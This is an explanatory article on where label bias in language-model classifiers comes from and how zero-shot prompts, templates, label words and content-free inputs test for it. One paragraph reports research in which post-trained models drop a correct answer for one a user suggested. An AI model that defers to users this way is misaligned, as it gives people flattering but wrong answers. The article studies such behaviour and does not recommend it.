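# Label Bias from Pre-training in Language Models, and How Prompts Test for It

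## What label bias is and where in training it could arise

Label bias is a language model's tendency, when classifying text, to favour one label for reasons unrelated to the right answer. The model may favour that label on every input, or only on inputs with some surface feature, such as a particular word. The remedy depends on where the bias came from, because rebalancing the labelled examples will do little if the model was already biased before it saw them.

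A well-known case comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. An NLI classifier usually chooses among three labels. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false, so the label is neutral.

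The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but many classifiers answer "entailment" because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, trained four models on MNLI, a large standard collection of labelled sentence pairs, and tested them on pairs like this one. All four nearly always answered "entailment". One of them, Google's language model BERT, got 0% right when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object. In a rerun with better training code, reported in *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on ordinary MNLI items but still only 9.5% on overlapping pairs whose right answer is not entailment.

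MNLI is the obvious possible source of BERT's tendency to infer entailment from shared words. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs in which this rule gives the right label and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. They considered whether the NLI data or the design of the models was responsible, and leaned towards the data. But BERT was pre-trained on more than three billion words of ordinary text before it was trained on any NLI pairs, and that text could also be a source.

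### How a classifier gets made

Pre-training is the first and longest stage, and it needs no human labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, blanked out most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. GPT-type models predict each word from the words before it. Either way, the model learns which words tend to occur together. BERT was also trained to decide whether one sentence followed another in the source text, so its pre-training already included a yes-or-no judgement on pairs of sentences, though about their order rather than their truth.

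Next, the developer fine-tunes the pre-trained model by adding a new output layer, with one row of weights for each label, and then training the whole model on labelled examples. For the smaller BERT with three labels, the new layer adds 2,304 weights to the about 110 million pre-trained ones.

Current models go through more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues the same word prediction on a selected mix of 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trains on long documents. The result, before any post-training, is called the base model. Post-training consists of instruction tuning (examples of requests with good answers), preference training (pairs of better and worse answers)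 and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass a check.

A base model may therefore have already seen tasks in training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training.

### Three things that papers call bias

A *label prior* is a model's preference among the labels when the input gives no evidence for any of them. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested ten models on 279 tasks and found preferences that hold regardless of the input in both base and instruction-tuned models. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-no questions and a strong bias towards option "1" on NLI questions with numbered answers. Llama 3.1 8B never chose option "2".

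A *feature-triggered label bias* is a shift towards one label caused by a surface feature of the input that does not determine the correct label. In the example of the actor and the judge, the feature is word overlap. A classifier can have this bias with almost no label prior. If it predicts "entailment" too often when the words overlap and too rarely when they don't, the two errors may cancel out over a whole test set.

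A *learned association*, by contrast, is a link between words or ideas that the model has absorbed from text, such as a stereotype or a remembered fact. Tests for stereotypes typically compare the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and involve no labels. But an association can still affect which label the model chooses. For example, a model trained on many statements that Rome is in Italy may label "Rome is in Italy" as entailed by a premise about football.

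Recent work on two of these phenomena points to opposite answers about where "bias" comes from. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed stereotype scores through more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the scores rose most steeply within roughly the first 7% of pre-training, and the later stages shifted the overall scores only slightly.

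Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied feature-triggered shifts, in which a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when a misleading cue is added, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often a model answered the plain question correctly and then switched to the cued letter. Llama 3.1 8B did this 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after post-training. In four of the five model families, the base model's count was at most 4% of the post-trained model's. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception, with 5,580 switches before post-training and about 3,680 after.

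These are counts, not rates, and they include only questions whose plain version the model answered correctly, so a base model that handles the question format badly would show few switches for that reason alone. But Gupta and colleagues also examined the base models' internal activations, a check that does not depend on the models' answers, and found at most a weak trace of the cue in those four families. Concluding from the stereotype result that bias comes from pre-training would therefore be wrong for cues in four of the five families.

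### Why task data came under suspicion first

In 2018, two groups trained NLI classifiers on the hypothesis alone, with the premise removed. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, such a classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

| Test data | Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only | Always guessing the commonest label |
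|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 53.9% | 55.5% | about 35% |
| MNLI, new genres | 52.3% | 55.2% | about 35% |

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on which words and word pairs occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and tested it on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, by the widest margin on SNLI, the Stanford collection that preceded MNLI.

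The explanation lies in how people made the data. For both SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" became "animal") or just deleted words. For neutral, they added a purpose or a cause. For contradiction, they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or mentioned a cat. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, and they trace some of them to the worked example in the SNLI instructions, which was about dogs in a field. The example contains the words "animals" and "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick", and workers copied all three.

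Deleting words from a premise to make a hypothesis also produces word overlap between the two. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model that learned from these pairs to associate shared words with entailment would have learned a real pattern in the data.

The artifacts also inflated the scores of full NLI models. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

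These experiments show that the labelled data are enough to teach the shortcut, since the word-counting classifier was trained on nothing else. They cannot show that a pre-trained model learned its shortcut from the same data, because that model already had tendencies from pre-training. Artifacts also occur in data that crowd workers didn't write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, a 2024 paper on NLI data written by language models, found that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on that data too. The models may have learned the crowd workers' habits from published datasets, or people and models alike may learn from ordinary text to write contradictions with "not".

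### Five explanations for a bias in a finished classifier

The candidates are the pre-training text, the task data, chance in training, an untrained output layer, and the prompt.

Pre-training text could cause label bias through frequency, if the model prefers label names it has read more often, or through association, if it prefers label names that often appeared near the words in the input. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model without task fine-tuning, random words in place of a message and asked it for a label. With random English words, the model had no preference between "hate" and "neutral". With random words from a collection of tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. The random tweet words had a topic but no message, so the preference most likely comes from the words they appear with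 in ordinary text.

Label bias could also arise by chance during fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. All 100 copies had between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on ordinary MNLI items, but their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Comparing one fine-tuned model with just one other can therefore show a large difference in bias that would disappear in a second run.

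In the standard set-up for using BERT as a classifier, the layer that turns its output into a label starts as random numbers, so before fine-tuning it can favour one label by itself. *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, as classifiers before any fine-tuning. RoBERTa labelled practically every SNLI pair a contradiction, and BERT called nearly every film review positive. The paper describes this as a bias of the pre-trained models, but the experiment does not separate such a bias from the effect of a random output layer, so it is weak evidence about pre-training.

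Prompting avoids the new layer because the model answers with words already in its vocabulary, but a preference for "no" may then be a preference for the word rather than the label it stands for. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) reports that such built-in class preferences account for much of the variation in results across prompts and label words. If rewording the question changes the preference, the wording is at least part of the cause.

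### What inheritance from pre-training would predict

If a label bias comes from pre-training, it should appear before the model is fine-tuned, persist when the task data changes, and change when the pre-training text changes. None of these predictions is decisive alone.

A bias that shows before fine-tuning could have come from the output layer or the prompt, as described above. The absence of a bias at that stage is more informative. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found little sign of word-overlap bias in BERT before fine-tuning. Even so, such a result is not quite conclusive. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, distinguish the latent bias that a model acquires in pre-training from the bias observed in its answers. On their account, fine-tuning can bring out a tendency that was already present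 but that earlier tests had not detected.

If a label bias persists after the task data are replaced, that reveals little about where the bias arose if the new data have the same flaws as the old. Replacing SNLI with MNLI would be a poor test because crowd workers wrote both to the same instructions, and a classifier that ignores the premise can beat chance on both.

Changing the pre-training text is the most direct test and the hardest to run cleanly, since few groups can afford to pre-train a model twice. Existing models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the text. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) compares LLaDA with iLLaDA, a related model pre-trained from scratch on other text, and finds that LLaDA's failure on the labels "positive" and "negative" disappears in iLLaDA. But iLLaDA was also trained on about five times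 as much text and with a different procedure, and the paper attributes the change to all these differences together.

If a label bias stays the same when the pre-training corpus changes, that result is also ambiguous, because the corpora might share whatever causes the bias. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on five different blends of two web corpora, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotype stayed between 61% and 63.5%. Stereotypes almost certainly come from pre-training text, so both corpora probably contain them to a similar degree.

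## Writing a prompt that reads the pre-trained model and nothing else

To test for label bias before fine-tuning, researchers have to get labels from a model that nobody has trained to give them. They usually rewrite the classification question as a text with a missing word, because the model learned to predict words in pre-training. A *zero-shot probe* is a prompt of this kind that contains no worked examples and is given to a model with no training on the task. Any preference for a label should then come from the pre-trained weights or the wording of the prompt, and researchers can vary the wording to tell the two apart.

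### From a sentence pair to a label

A *template* is the fixed wording that turns an example into text with a slot for the model to fill. Schick and Schütze devised one for NLI, which Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, also used. It puts a question mark and a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, so the pair about the actor and the judge becomes:

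> The actor was paid by the judge? ____, the actor paid the judge.

The researcher then picks a *label word* for each label, a word whose probability in the slot stands for that label. Schick and Schütze used "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The researcher reads off the three that matter and divides each by their total:

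P(label) = p(its label word) / (sum of p over all the label words)

Suppose the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.020, "maybe" 0.001 and "no" 0.009. Dividing each by their total, 0.030, gives 67% for entailment, 3% for neutral and 30% for contradiction, so the model predicts entailment.

The total is also worth reporting, because the percentages would be the same if all three probabilities were a thousand times smaller, even though the model would then give nearly all its probability to other words. *Correcting Language Model Bias for Text Classification in True Zero-Shot Learning* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows that an input that fits none of the classes can still come out at nearly 100% for one of them after dividing by the total. A strong preference among the three words is therefore poor evidence of a label bias when the model gives all of them very low probabilities.

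GPT-type models predict each word only from the words before it. In Schick and Schütze's template, the blank comes before the hypothesis, so such a model would fill it without using the hypothesis. The researcher can instead put the blank at the end, as in "The actor was paid by the judge. Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? Answer:", and compare the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the next word. The researcher can also keep the blank in the middle, insert each label word in turn, and compare the probabilities of the three complete texts.

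Some label words split into several tokens. For a next-word model, the probability of such a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. If the pieces of "contradiction" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.95, the whole word has a probability of about 0.0086. Some researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the pieces, which here is 0.20. This correction would rank "contradiction" above a one-token label with a probability of 0.05, even though the model gives that label almost six times the probability of "contradiction". Reading only the first piece is also unreliable, because other words may start with it. In a masked model such as BERT, a split word needs several blanks, and the number of blanks changes the prompt. The simplest solution is to choose label words that are single tokens in every model under comparison.

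### The untrained output layer

Unlike a prompt, the standard classifier set-up relies on a randomly initialized output layer, and the software that loads the model warns about this. *Weights not downloading*, a thread on the forum of Hugging Face, whose library is commonly used to load these models, reproduces the warning for BERT. It lists BERT's word-prediction weights, which turn the model's internal state into words, as unused, and the classifier's weights, which have not been trained, as "newly initialized". In a similar thread, *Some weights of BertForSequenceClassification were not initialized from the model*, j35t3r quotes the advice that comes with the warning: "You should probably TRAIN this model on a down-stream task".

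This is the main problem with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which BERT and RoBERTa gave nearly every item the same label before any fine-tuning. They measured the effect with a score called prediction bias:

PB = | (T₁ − T₂) / (T₁ + T₂) − (D₁ − D₂) / (D₁ + D₂) |

T₁ is the number of times the model predicts the label it uses most, and T₂ is the number of times it predicts the label it uses least. D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of test items whose true labels are those two. A model scores 0 if its predictions match the true proportions. If it gives every item the same label, it scores 1 on a balanced test set and up to 2 on an unbalanced one.

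On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, BERT scored 0.97 and RoBERTa 1.00. On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, RoBERTa scored 1.26. It labeled all 20,215 pairs as paraphrases, although only 7,447 are, so the score is 1 − (7,447 − 12,768) / 20,215. With three labels the measure is cruder because it leaves out the middle label. A classifier that splits its answers evenly between two labels and never uses the third also scores about 1 on balanced data.

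Chen and colleagues used direct fine-tuning, which normally adds a new output layer. They do not report how they set that layer's weights for the test without training, and their paper links to no code. A layer with random weights could easily produce scores like theirs. For each input, the pre-trained model produces a list of numbers, *h*. A two-label classifier has one row of weights per label, w₀ and w₁, and predicts the label whose row gives the higher score, so it chooses label 1 whenever (w₁ − w₀) · h is positive. Each *h* is the sum of *m*, the average over all inputs, and *d*, the part specific to that input. If *m* is much larger than *d*, the sign of (w₁ − w₀) · m determines nearly every prediction, so nearly every input gets the same label, and the random weights determine which label that is.

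In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) developed the general theory and proved that an untrained network can put almost all inputs in one class even when the classes are identical and the network has no built-in offset for either. According to *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), the predictions become one-sided when the average scores of the output nodes differ more from each other than a single node's score varies from input to input.

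Francazi and colleagues also tested three pre-trained image models with a new random output layer, the closest parallel to Chen and colleagues' set-up. All three models showed the bias on pictures of cats and dogs. The bias grew stronger in the two models where they replaced the single layer with a deeper untrained network. This effect of depth may explain why RoBERTa scored higher than BERT, since Hugging Face's standard classifier gives RoBERTa two new layers and BERT only one. Francazi and colleagues tested no language models, but the argument about *m* and *d* does not depend on the type of input.

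The control is to redraw the output layer many times, keep the pre-trained weights and the test items fixed, and record which label wins each time. Before training, only the developer's numbering connects a row of the layer to the label "positive". If the rows come from the same random distribution, either of two rows is equally likely to score higher, so over many draws "positive" and "negative" must win equally often, whatever the model learned in pre-training. Francazi and colleagues found this balance when they averaged over many untrained networks. Pre-training can affect how one-sided the predictions are, but not which label they favour. If one label keeps winning, the code is probably reusing the same layer.

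Chen and colleagues' figures, which are averages over five runs, suggest that this happened. RoBERTa's average accuracy on the Quora pairs was 36.84%, exactly the share of true paraphrases, so it must have answered "paraphrase" every time in all five runs. Its accuracy on the film reviews, 50.17%, is likewise exactly the share of positive reviews. If each run had used a new layer, the chance of five one-sided runs all favoring the same answer would have been 1 in 16 for each dataset. Most likely, the five runs shared one layer or the untrained models were tested only once.

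The bias also shrank quickly during fine-tuning. BERT's score fell from 0.97 to 0.41 after nine film reviews and to 0.05 after about 200. This would be unsurprising if the bias were an accident of the output layer, but fine-tuning might override a real preference just as quickly. BERT and RoBERTa may well have label preferences from pre-training, but a test could detect them only through the models' word-prediction layers.

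### Why a tuned prompt is not a neutral instrument

Researchers often search for the prompt that gives the most correct answers on a set of labelled examples. This search can fit the prompt to the label frequencies in those examples. A test of where a bias came from then has the problem that prompting was supposed to avoid, because the bias may come from the examples instead of pre-training.

The clearest evidence comes from factual probing, in which a researcher tests what a model knows by having it complete statements such as "Dante was born in ____". The answers serve as labels. The standard test, LAMA, covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts each. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared four kinds of prompt on it. People wrote the LAMA prompts by hand. LPAQA collects alternative phrasings from text and paraphrases, and keeps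 those that do best on training facts. AutoPrompt searches for any string of words, readable or not, that raises the probability of the right answers. OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, replaces the prompt's words with numerical vectors and adjusts those directly.

All the tuned prompts beat the hand-written ones. To see where the gain came from, Zhong and colleagues set apart the test facts that a classifier could guess using only the training facts. For "continent", for example, the most common answer in the training facts is Antarctica, and answering "Antarctica" every time is correct for 72% of the test items.

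| Facts put to BERT-base | Hand-written prompts | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable from the tuning data | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Other facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 percentage points over the hand-written prompts on facts that could be guessed from the tuning data, but only 2 on the harder facts. OptiPrompt gained 9 points on the harder facts, but most of its advantage was also on the guessable ones.

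Zhong and colleagues then ran a more direct control by tuning prompts on a network with BERT's design but random weights. This network had no pre-training, so any right answers beyond chance must come from the tuning. OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on it, against 50.8% on the pre-trained BERT. The random network got most of its right answers by giving the most common answer for the relation every time, but when the relation was the language a person speaks, the tuned prompt sometimes got it to answer "English" for some people and "French" for others. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, cites a later paper in which Ishibashi and colleagues also retrieved facts from random models.

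Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because a random network is harder to tune and the control can therefore underestimate what a prompt learns. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on the random network, but on the pre-trained BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, for the position a person held, contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated". BERT completed it with "bishop" for every person in the test, although only 27.3% of them were bishops. Someone who did not know how that prompt was made might conclude that BERT has an overwhelming prior for "bishop".

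A prompt that succeeds on a random network must therefore have absorbed its tuning data, but a prompt that fails may have absorbed it too. A probe for label bias should use prompts that nobody tuned. Picking the best of ten hand-written templates by accuracy on labelled examples is also tuning, though mild, and so is LPAQA's selection of paraphrases.

Worked examples in the prompt are also unsafe because they carry their own labels. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-3 in which changing the number and order of the examples moved accuracy from near chance to near the best known results.

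### Rewording the template

Hand-written prompts can also shift the answers, sometimes through a single added letter. When Zhong and colleagues gave BERT the prompt "has the position of ____", it answered "bishop" for 9.5% of people. Changing the prompt to "has the position of a ____" raised that to 50.9%. One plausible reason is that "a" calls for a noun that starts with a consonant.

Zhao and colleagues found an equally large effect in ordinary text classification. They gave RoBERTa-large 7,600 news items, 1,900 from each of four topics, with the label words "politics", "sports", "business" and "technology". They kept the model, the items and the label words the same and changed only the template:

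| RoBERTa-large's answer | Template "A ____ news:" before the item | Template "This topic is about ____" after the item |
|---|---|---|
| politics | 392 | 1,530 |
| sports | 2,291 | 1,897 |
| business | 3,705 | 1,232 |
| technology | 1,212 | 2,941 |

The model overused "business" with one template and "technology" with the other. Switching from the first to the second raised the number of politics items it got right from 356 to 1,214 and lowered the number of business items from 1,767 to 885. A researcher who had tried only the first template could have reported a bias towards business news and looked for its cause in the pre-training text, where "business news" may simply be a common phrase.

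Some results depend less on the prompt's wording. Utama and colleagues tried four combinations of template and label words for NLI on an untuned RoBERTa-large. Its accuracy on MNLI ranged from 44.5% to 51.1%, but its score on a test of word overlap stayed between 61.3% and 62.6%. Three of the four combinations came from an automatic search, with label words as odd as "Fine", "Plus" and "Otherwise", so they are not the best choice for testing where a bias comes from. Still, a result that holds across such different wordings is unlikely to be due to just one of them.

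### Removing the subject from the prompt

Rewording a prompt shows that its template affects the answer. To see the template's own effect, a researcher can remove the subject and check which answer the rest of the prompt makes most likely. This is a special case of the content-free input, a placeholder that replaces the example.

*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for LAMA's prompts by replacing the subject with a second blank. Given only "____ is affiliated with the ____ religion", BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also answered "Christian" when the subject was "Albanians", for which the test's answer is "Muslim". The paper followed up *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao and colleagues, 2021), which had concluded that such answers depend more on the prompt than on the model's knowledge.

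Xu and colleagues measured how far the answers to each subjectless prompt were from an even spread over all the candidate answers. Every prompt they tried was biased, and AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt were more biased than the hand-written prompts on BERT. They also calculated what share of LAMA facts a model would get right by always giving the top answer to the subjectless prompt. For BERT-base, this was 5.2% with hand-written prompts, 13.5% with AutoPrompt and 16.5% with OptiPrompt. On WIKI-UNI, a test with the same relations but evenly distributed answers, the share was under 2% for all three. The top answers matched the most common answers in LAMA, so the bias had been raising LAMA scores.

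Xu and colleagues subtracted the model's internal representation of the subjectless prompt from that of the full prompt. This shrank OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts on LAMA from 12.6 points to 1.7 and changed the answer for Albanians to "Muslim". On the balanced test, it raised accuracy from 20.0% to 24.2% for BERT-base with hand-written prompts and from 27.5% to 31.9% for the much larger Llama 2 7B, so the wording had been preventing these models from recalling some facts they had learned.

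An even spread of probability across the possible answers is a debatable standard for factual prompts. When the prompt names no subject, "Christian" is a better guess than the name of a small religion, so part of what Xu and colleagues count as bias is a sensible estimate. This objection is weaker for NLI, where the label names carry no such information about the world and the usual test sets are balanced.

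Pre-training also contributes to prompt bias. BERT must have learned from text that "Christian" often appears near "affiliated" and "religion". But a preference that appears with one wording and disappears with another is tied to that wording. It is little evidence of how the model would treat the same label in a different prompt, or after fine-tuning, when there may be no prompt.

### Swapping the label words

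A model that favours contradiction in a yes-no prompt may just favour the word "no". Replacing the words, for example with "true" and "false", is only a partial check, because the model could also favour the word "false". Swapping "yes" and "no", so that "no" stands for the opposite label, is more informative.

Take a two-way version of NLI, entailment or not. The prompt "Does it follow that the actor paid the judge?" makes "yes" the word for entailment. "Could it be false that the actor paid the judge?" makes "no" the word for entailment. Let s₁ be the log-odds of entailment with the first question, that is, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other label. Let s₂ be the log-odds of entailment with the reversed question. If the preferences for label and word simply add up, then:

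preference for the label = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

preference for the word "yes" = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Suppose that entailment's average log-odds over a balanced set of items are −0.85 with the first question and 1.39 with the reversed one, equivalent to 30% and 80%. The label preference is then 0.27, equivalent to 57% for entailment, and the word preference is −1.12, equivalent to 75% for "no". The model slightly favours entailment and strongly favours "no", but someone who used only the first question would have reported a bias against entailment.

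The method assumes that the model understands the reversed question, which older models may not. Xu and colleagues cite work by Kassner and Schütze in which pre-trained models could not tell negated statements from plain ones. If accuracy falls sharply when the question is reversed, the two log-odds are not comparable. With a model that can follow instructions, the researcher can keep the question unchanged and swap arbitrary answer codes instead, such as X for entailment and Y for the rest.

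### Option letters and option positions

Prompts for current models often list the possible answers with letters or numbers, and the model replies with one of these. This avoids label words of unequal frequency, but the model may prefer a particular symbol or a particular position in the list. *RBCorr* reports a strong bias towards option "1" on NLI questions, which could be a preference for the digit 1, for whatever comes first, or for the label that was listed first.

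Reordering the answers while keeping the numbers in sequence separates a preference for a label from a preference for its number or position. If "entailment" moves from first to third place and the model still picks option 1, it was not favouring entailment. Three labels can appear in six orders, but the original order and its two rotations are enough to put every label in every place once.

Option 1 comes first in all of these lists, so a preference for the digit 1 looks the same as a preference for first place. To tell them apart, the researcher can number the first item 2 and the second item 1. A model that prefers the digit 1 will then pick the second item, and one that prefers first place will pick the first. The researcher can also remove the numbers and have the model answer with the option's text. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng and colleagues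 (2023) made changes of this kind in tests of 20 models. They traced most of the preference to the option letters and found that position had a smaller and less regular effect.

A preference for the letter "A" could well come from pre-training, where "A" is common both as a word and as an answer. But that preference would not explain a bias towards entailment in a classifier with its own output layer, since the classifier never produces the letter.

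### How many prompts a claim needs

There should be enough templates that agreement between them is unlikely to be luck. Suppose the model has no preference of its own and each template pushes it towards one label at random. With two labels, the probability that all templates favour the same label is 1 in 8 for four templates and 1 in 32 for six. With three labels, it is 1 in 27 for four templates. These probabilities are lower limits, because templates by one author tend to share words and therefore biases.

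| What to vary | Minimum | What a change in the favourite label points to |
|---|---|---|
| Template | six wordings for two labels, four for three | the wording |
| Label words | two sets of words | the words |
| Which word stands for which label | each word used for each label | the words |
| Order of listed options | each label once in each place | the letter or the place |
| Letters or numbers on the options | one list out of sequence and one without them | the letter or number |

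The last two rows apply only to prompts that list the options. The researcher should also run each template once with the example removed, to see which label the model favours from the template alone. For a two-label task without listed options, six templates, two sets of words and both assignments make 24 prompts per example, which takes little compute because the model needs no training. The researcher should choose the prompts before looking at any labelled results and publish the outcome for all 24, including the total probability the model gave the label words. If the model favours the same label in nearly all of them, the bias belongs to the model as tested. For a base model with a modern mid-training stage, that bias may still include what the model learned from task data.

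## Measuring which label the model prefers when the input says nothing

Researchers can measure a model's label prior by replacing the example with a content-free input, such as "N/A". They can then use the measurement to correct the model's answers. Most of the people who developed this method wanted the correction to raise accuracy, so their experiments give only indirect evidence about where the prior comes from.

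### The content-free test and its correction

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) devised the test for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. In one prompt, they labelled "Subpar acting" as negative and "Beautiful film" as positive, then asked the model to rate "N/A". A model with no preference would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Their correction, which they call contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the placeholder and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

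r(label) = P(label | input) / P(label | placeholder)

corrected P(label) = r(label) / (sum of r over all the labels)

Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.7 and non-entailment 0.3 for a placeholder input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real pair of sentences. Dividing each label's probability for the real pair by its probability for the placeholder gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for entailment and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for non-entailment. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61. The prediction changes to non-entailment because the model gives entailment a lower probability for the real pair than for the placeholder. With two labels, this correction is the same as raising the threshold for predicting entailment from 0.5 to 0.7.

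The wrong threshold can make a model look much less capable than it is. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 called too many negative reviews positive. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate, so the model could already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

They averaged the probabilities over three placeholders: "N/A", the empty string and the text of BERT's blank marker. For finding the origin of a preference, the runs without worked examples matter most, because only the template and the label words can then affect the prior:

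| Accuracy without worked examples | GPT-3 175B, raw | GPT-3 175B, corrected | GPT-2, raw | GPT-2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News, 4 labels) | 43.9% | 73.9% | 44.0% | 60.0% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia, 14 labels) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 64.3% | 58.3% |
| Film reviews (SST-2, 2 labels) | 71.6% | 75.8% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| NLI (CB, 3 labels) | 30.4% | 48.2% | 44.6% | 17.9% |
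| NLI (RTE, 2 labels) | 57.8% | 57.8% | 51.0% | 48.5% |

The large gains on news topics show that a label preference caused many of the errors there. The NLI results are erratic. On CB, the correction lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 44.6% to 17.9%, far below the 33% expected from random guessing. Either the preference measured with the placeholder differed from GPT-2's preference on real sentence pairs, or that preference happened to raise accuracy on CB, whose labels are unbalanced.

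### Three sources of a label preference

Fei and colleagues divide label preferences by source: the label words alone, the context in the prompt, and the domain of the task.

A model's preference for a label word itself persists whatever the prompt contains. On DBPedia, which has the same number of items for each topic, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This kind of preference can come from pre-training, perhaps because some words are more common in the training text.

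The context includes the template and any worked examples. When Zhao and colleagues gave a small GPT-3 model three positive reviews followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. The tendency to repeat the latest answer must come from training, but the prompt determined which label the model favoured. Such a preference is therefore no evidence that pre-training favoured "Negative". Leaving out the worked examples removes this preference, but not the template's influence.

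The domain matters because a task's vocabulary may be associated with one label in ordinary text. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts medical descriptions into "sick" and "healthy". People write such descriptions mostly about the sick, so even the neutral words in them may bias the model towards "sick". This bias, too, can come from pre-training.

To measure the effect of the domain, Fei and colleagues pool the words of the task's unlabelled texts and draw as many at random as an average text contains. The result has the vocabulary of the task but no grammar and no message. They have the model label 20 such strings and average the probabilities. They then compare this average with the model's answers to random English words:

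domain bias = ½ × sum over labels of | P(label | random English words) − P(label | random task words) |

By this measure, GPT-J had a domain bias of about 0.45 in the hate-speech test described earlier. The bias disappeared when Fei and colleagues replaced the labels "hate" and "neutral" with "X" and "Y", or with "favor" and "against". GPT-J had therefore linked the tweets' vocabulary to the word "hate" itself, not to whichever label stood for hateful messages.

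The correction can also divide by the label probabilities for random task words instead of those for "N/A". With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J had a macro-F1 of 56.0 on three sets of tweets before correction. (Macro-F1 is an accuracy-like score that counts every label equally, however rare.) The "N/A" correction lowered it to 30.9, and the task-word correction raised it to 65.9.

The same datasets produced large domain biases in GPT-J and in four sizes of GPT-3. This is consistent with the biases coming from pre-training, since all five models learned from broadly similar web text. Of the 24 datasets that Fei and colleagues tried, those for detecting hate speech and similar content had the most domain bias, and those for NLI had the least. Sentence pairs in NLI can be about anything, so there is little reason for their vocabulary to be associated with "entailment" or "contradiction".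 A label prior in NLI more likely comes from the label words or the template.

### Is the placeholder really empty?

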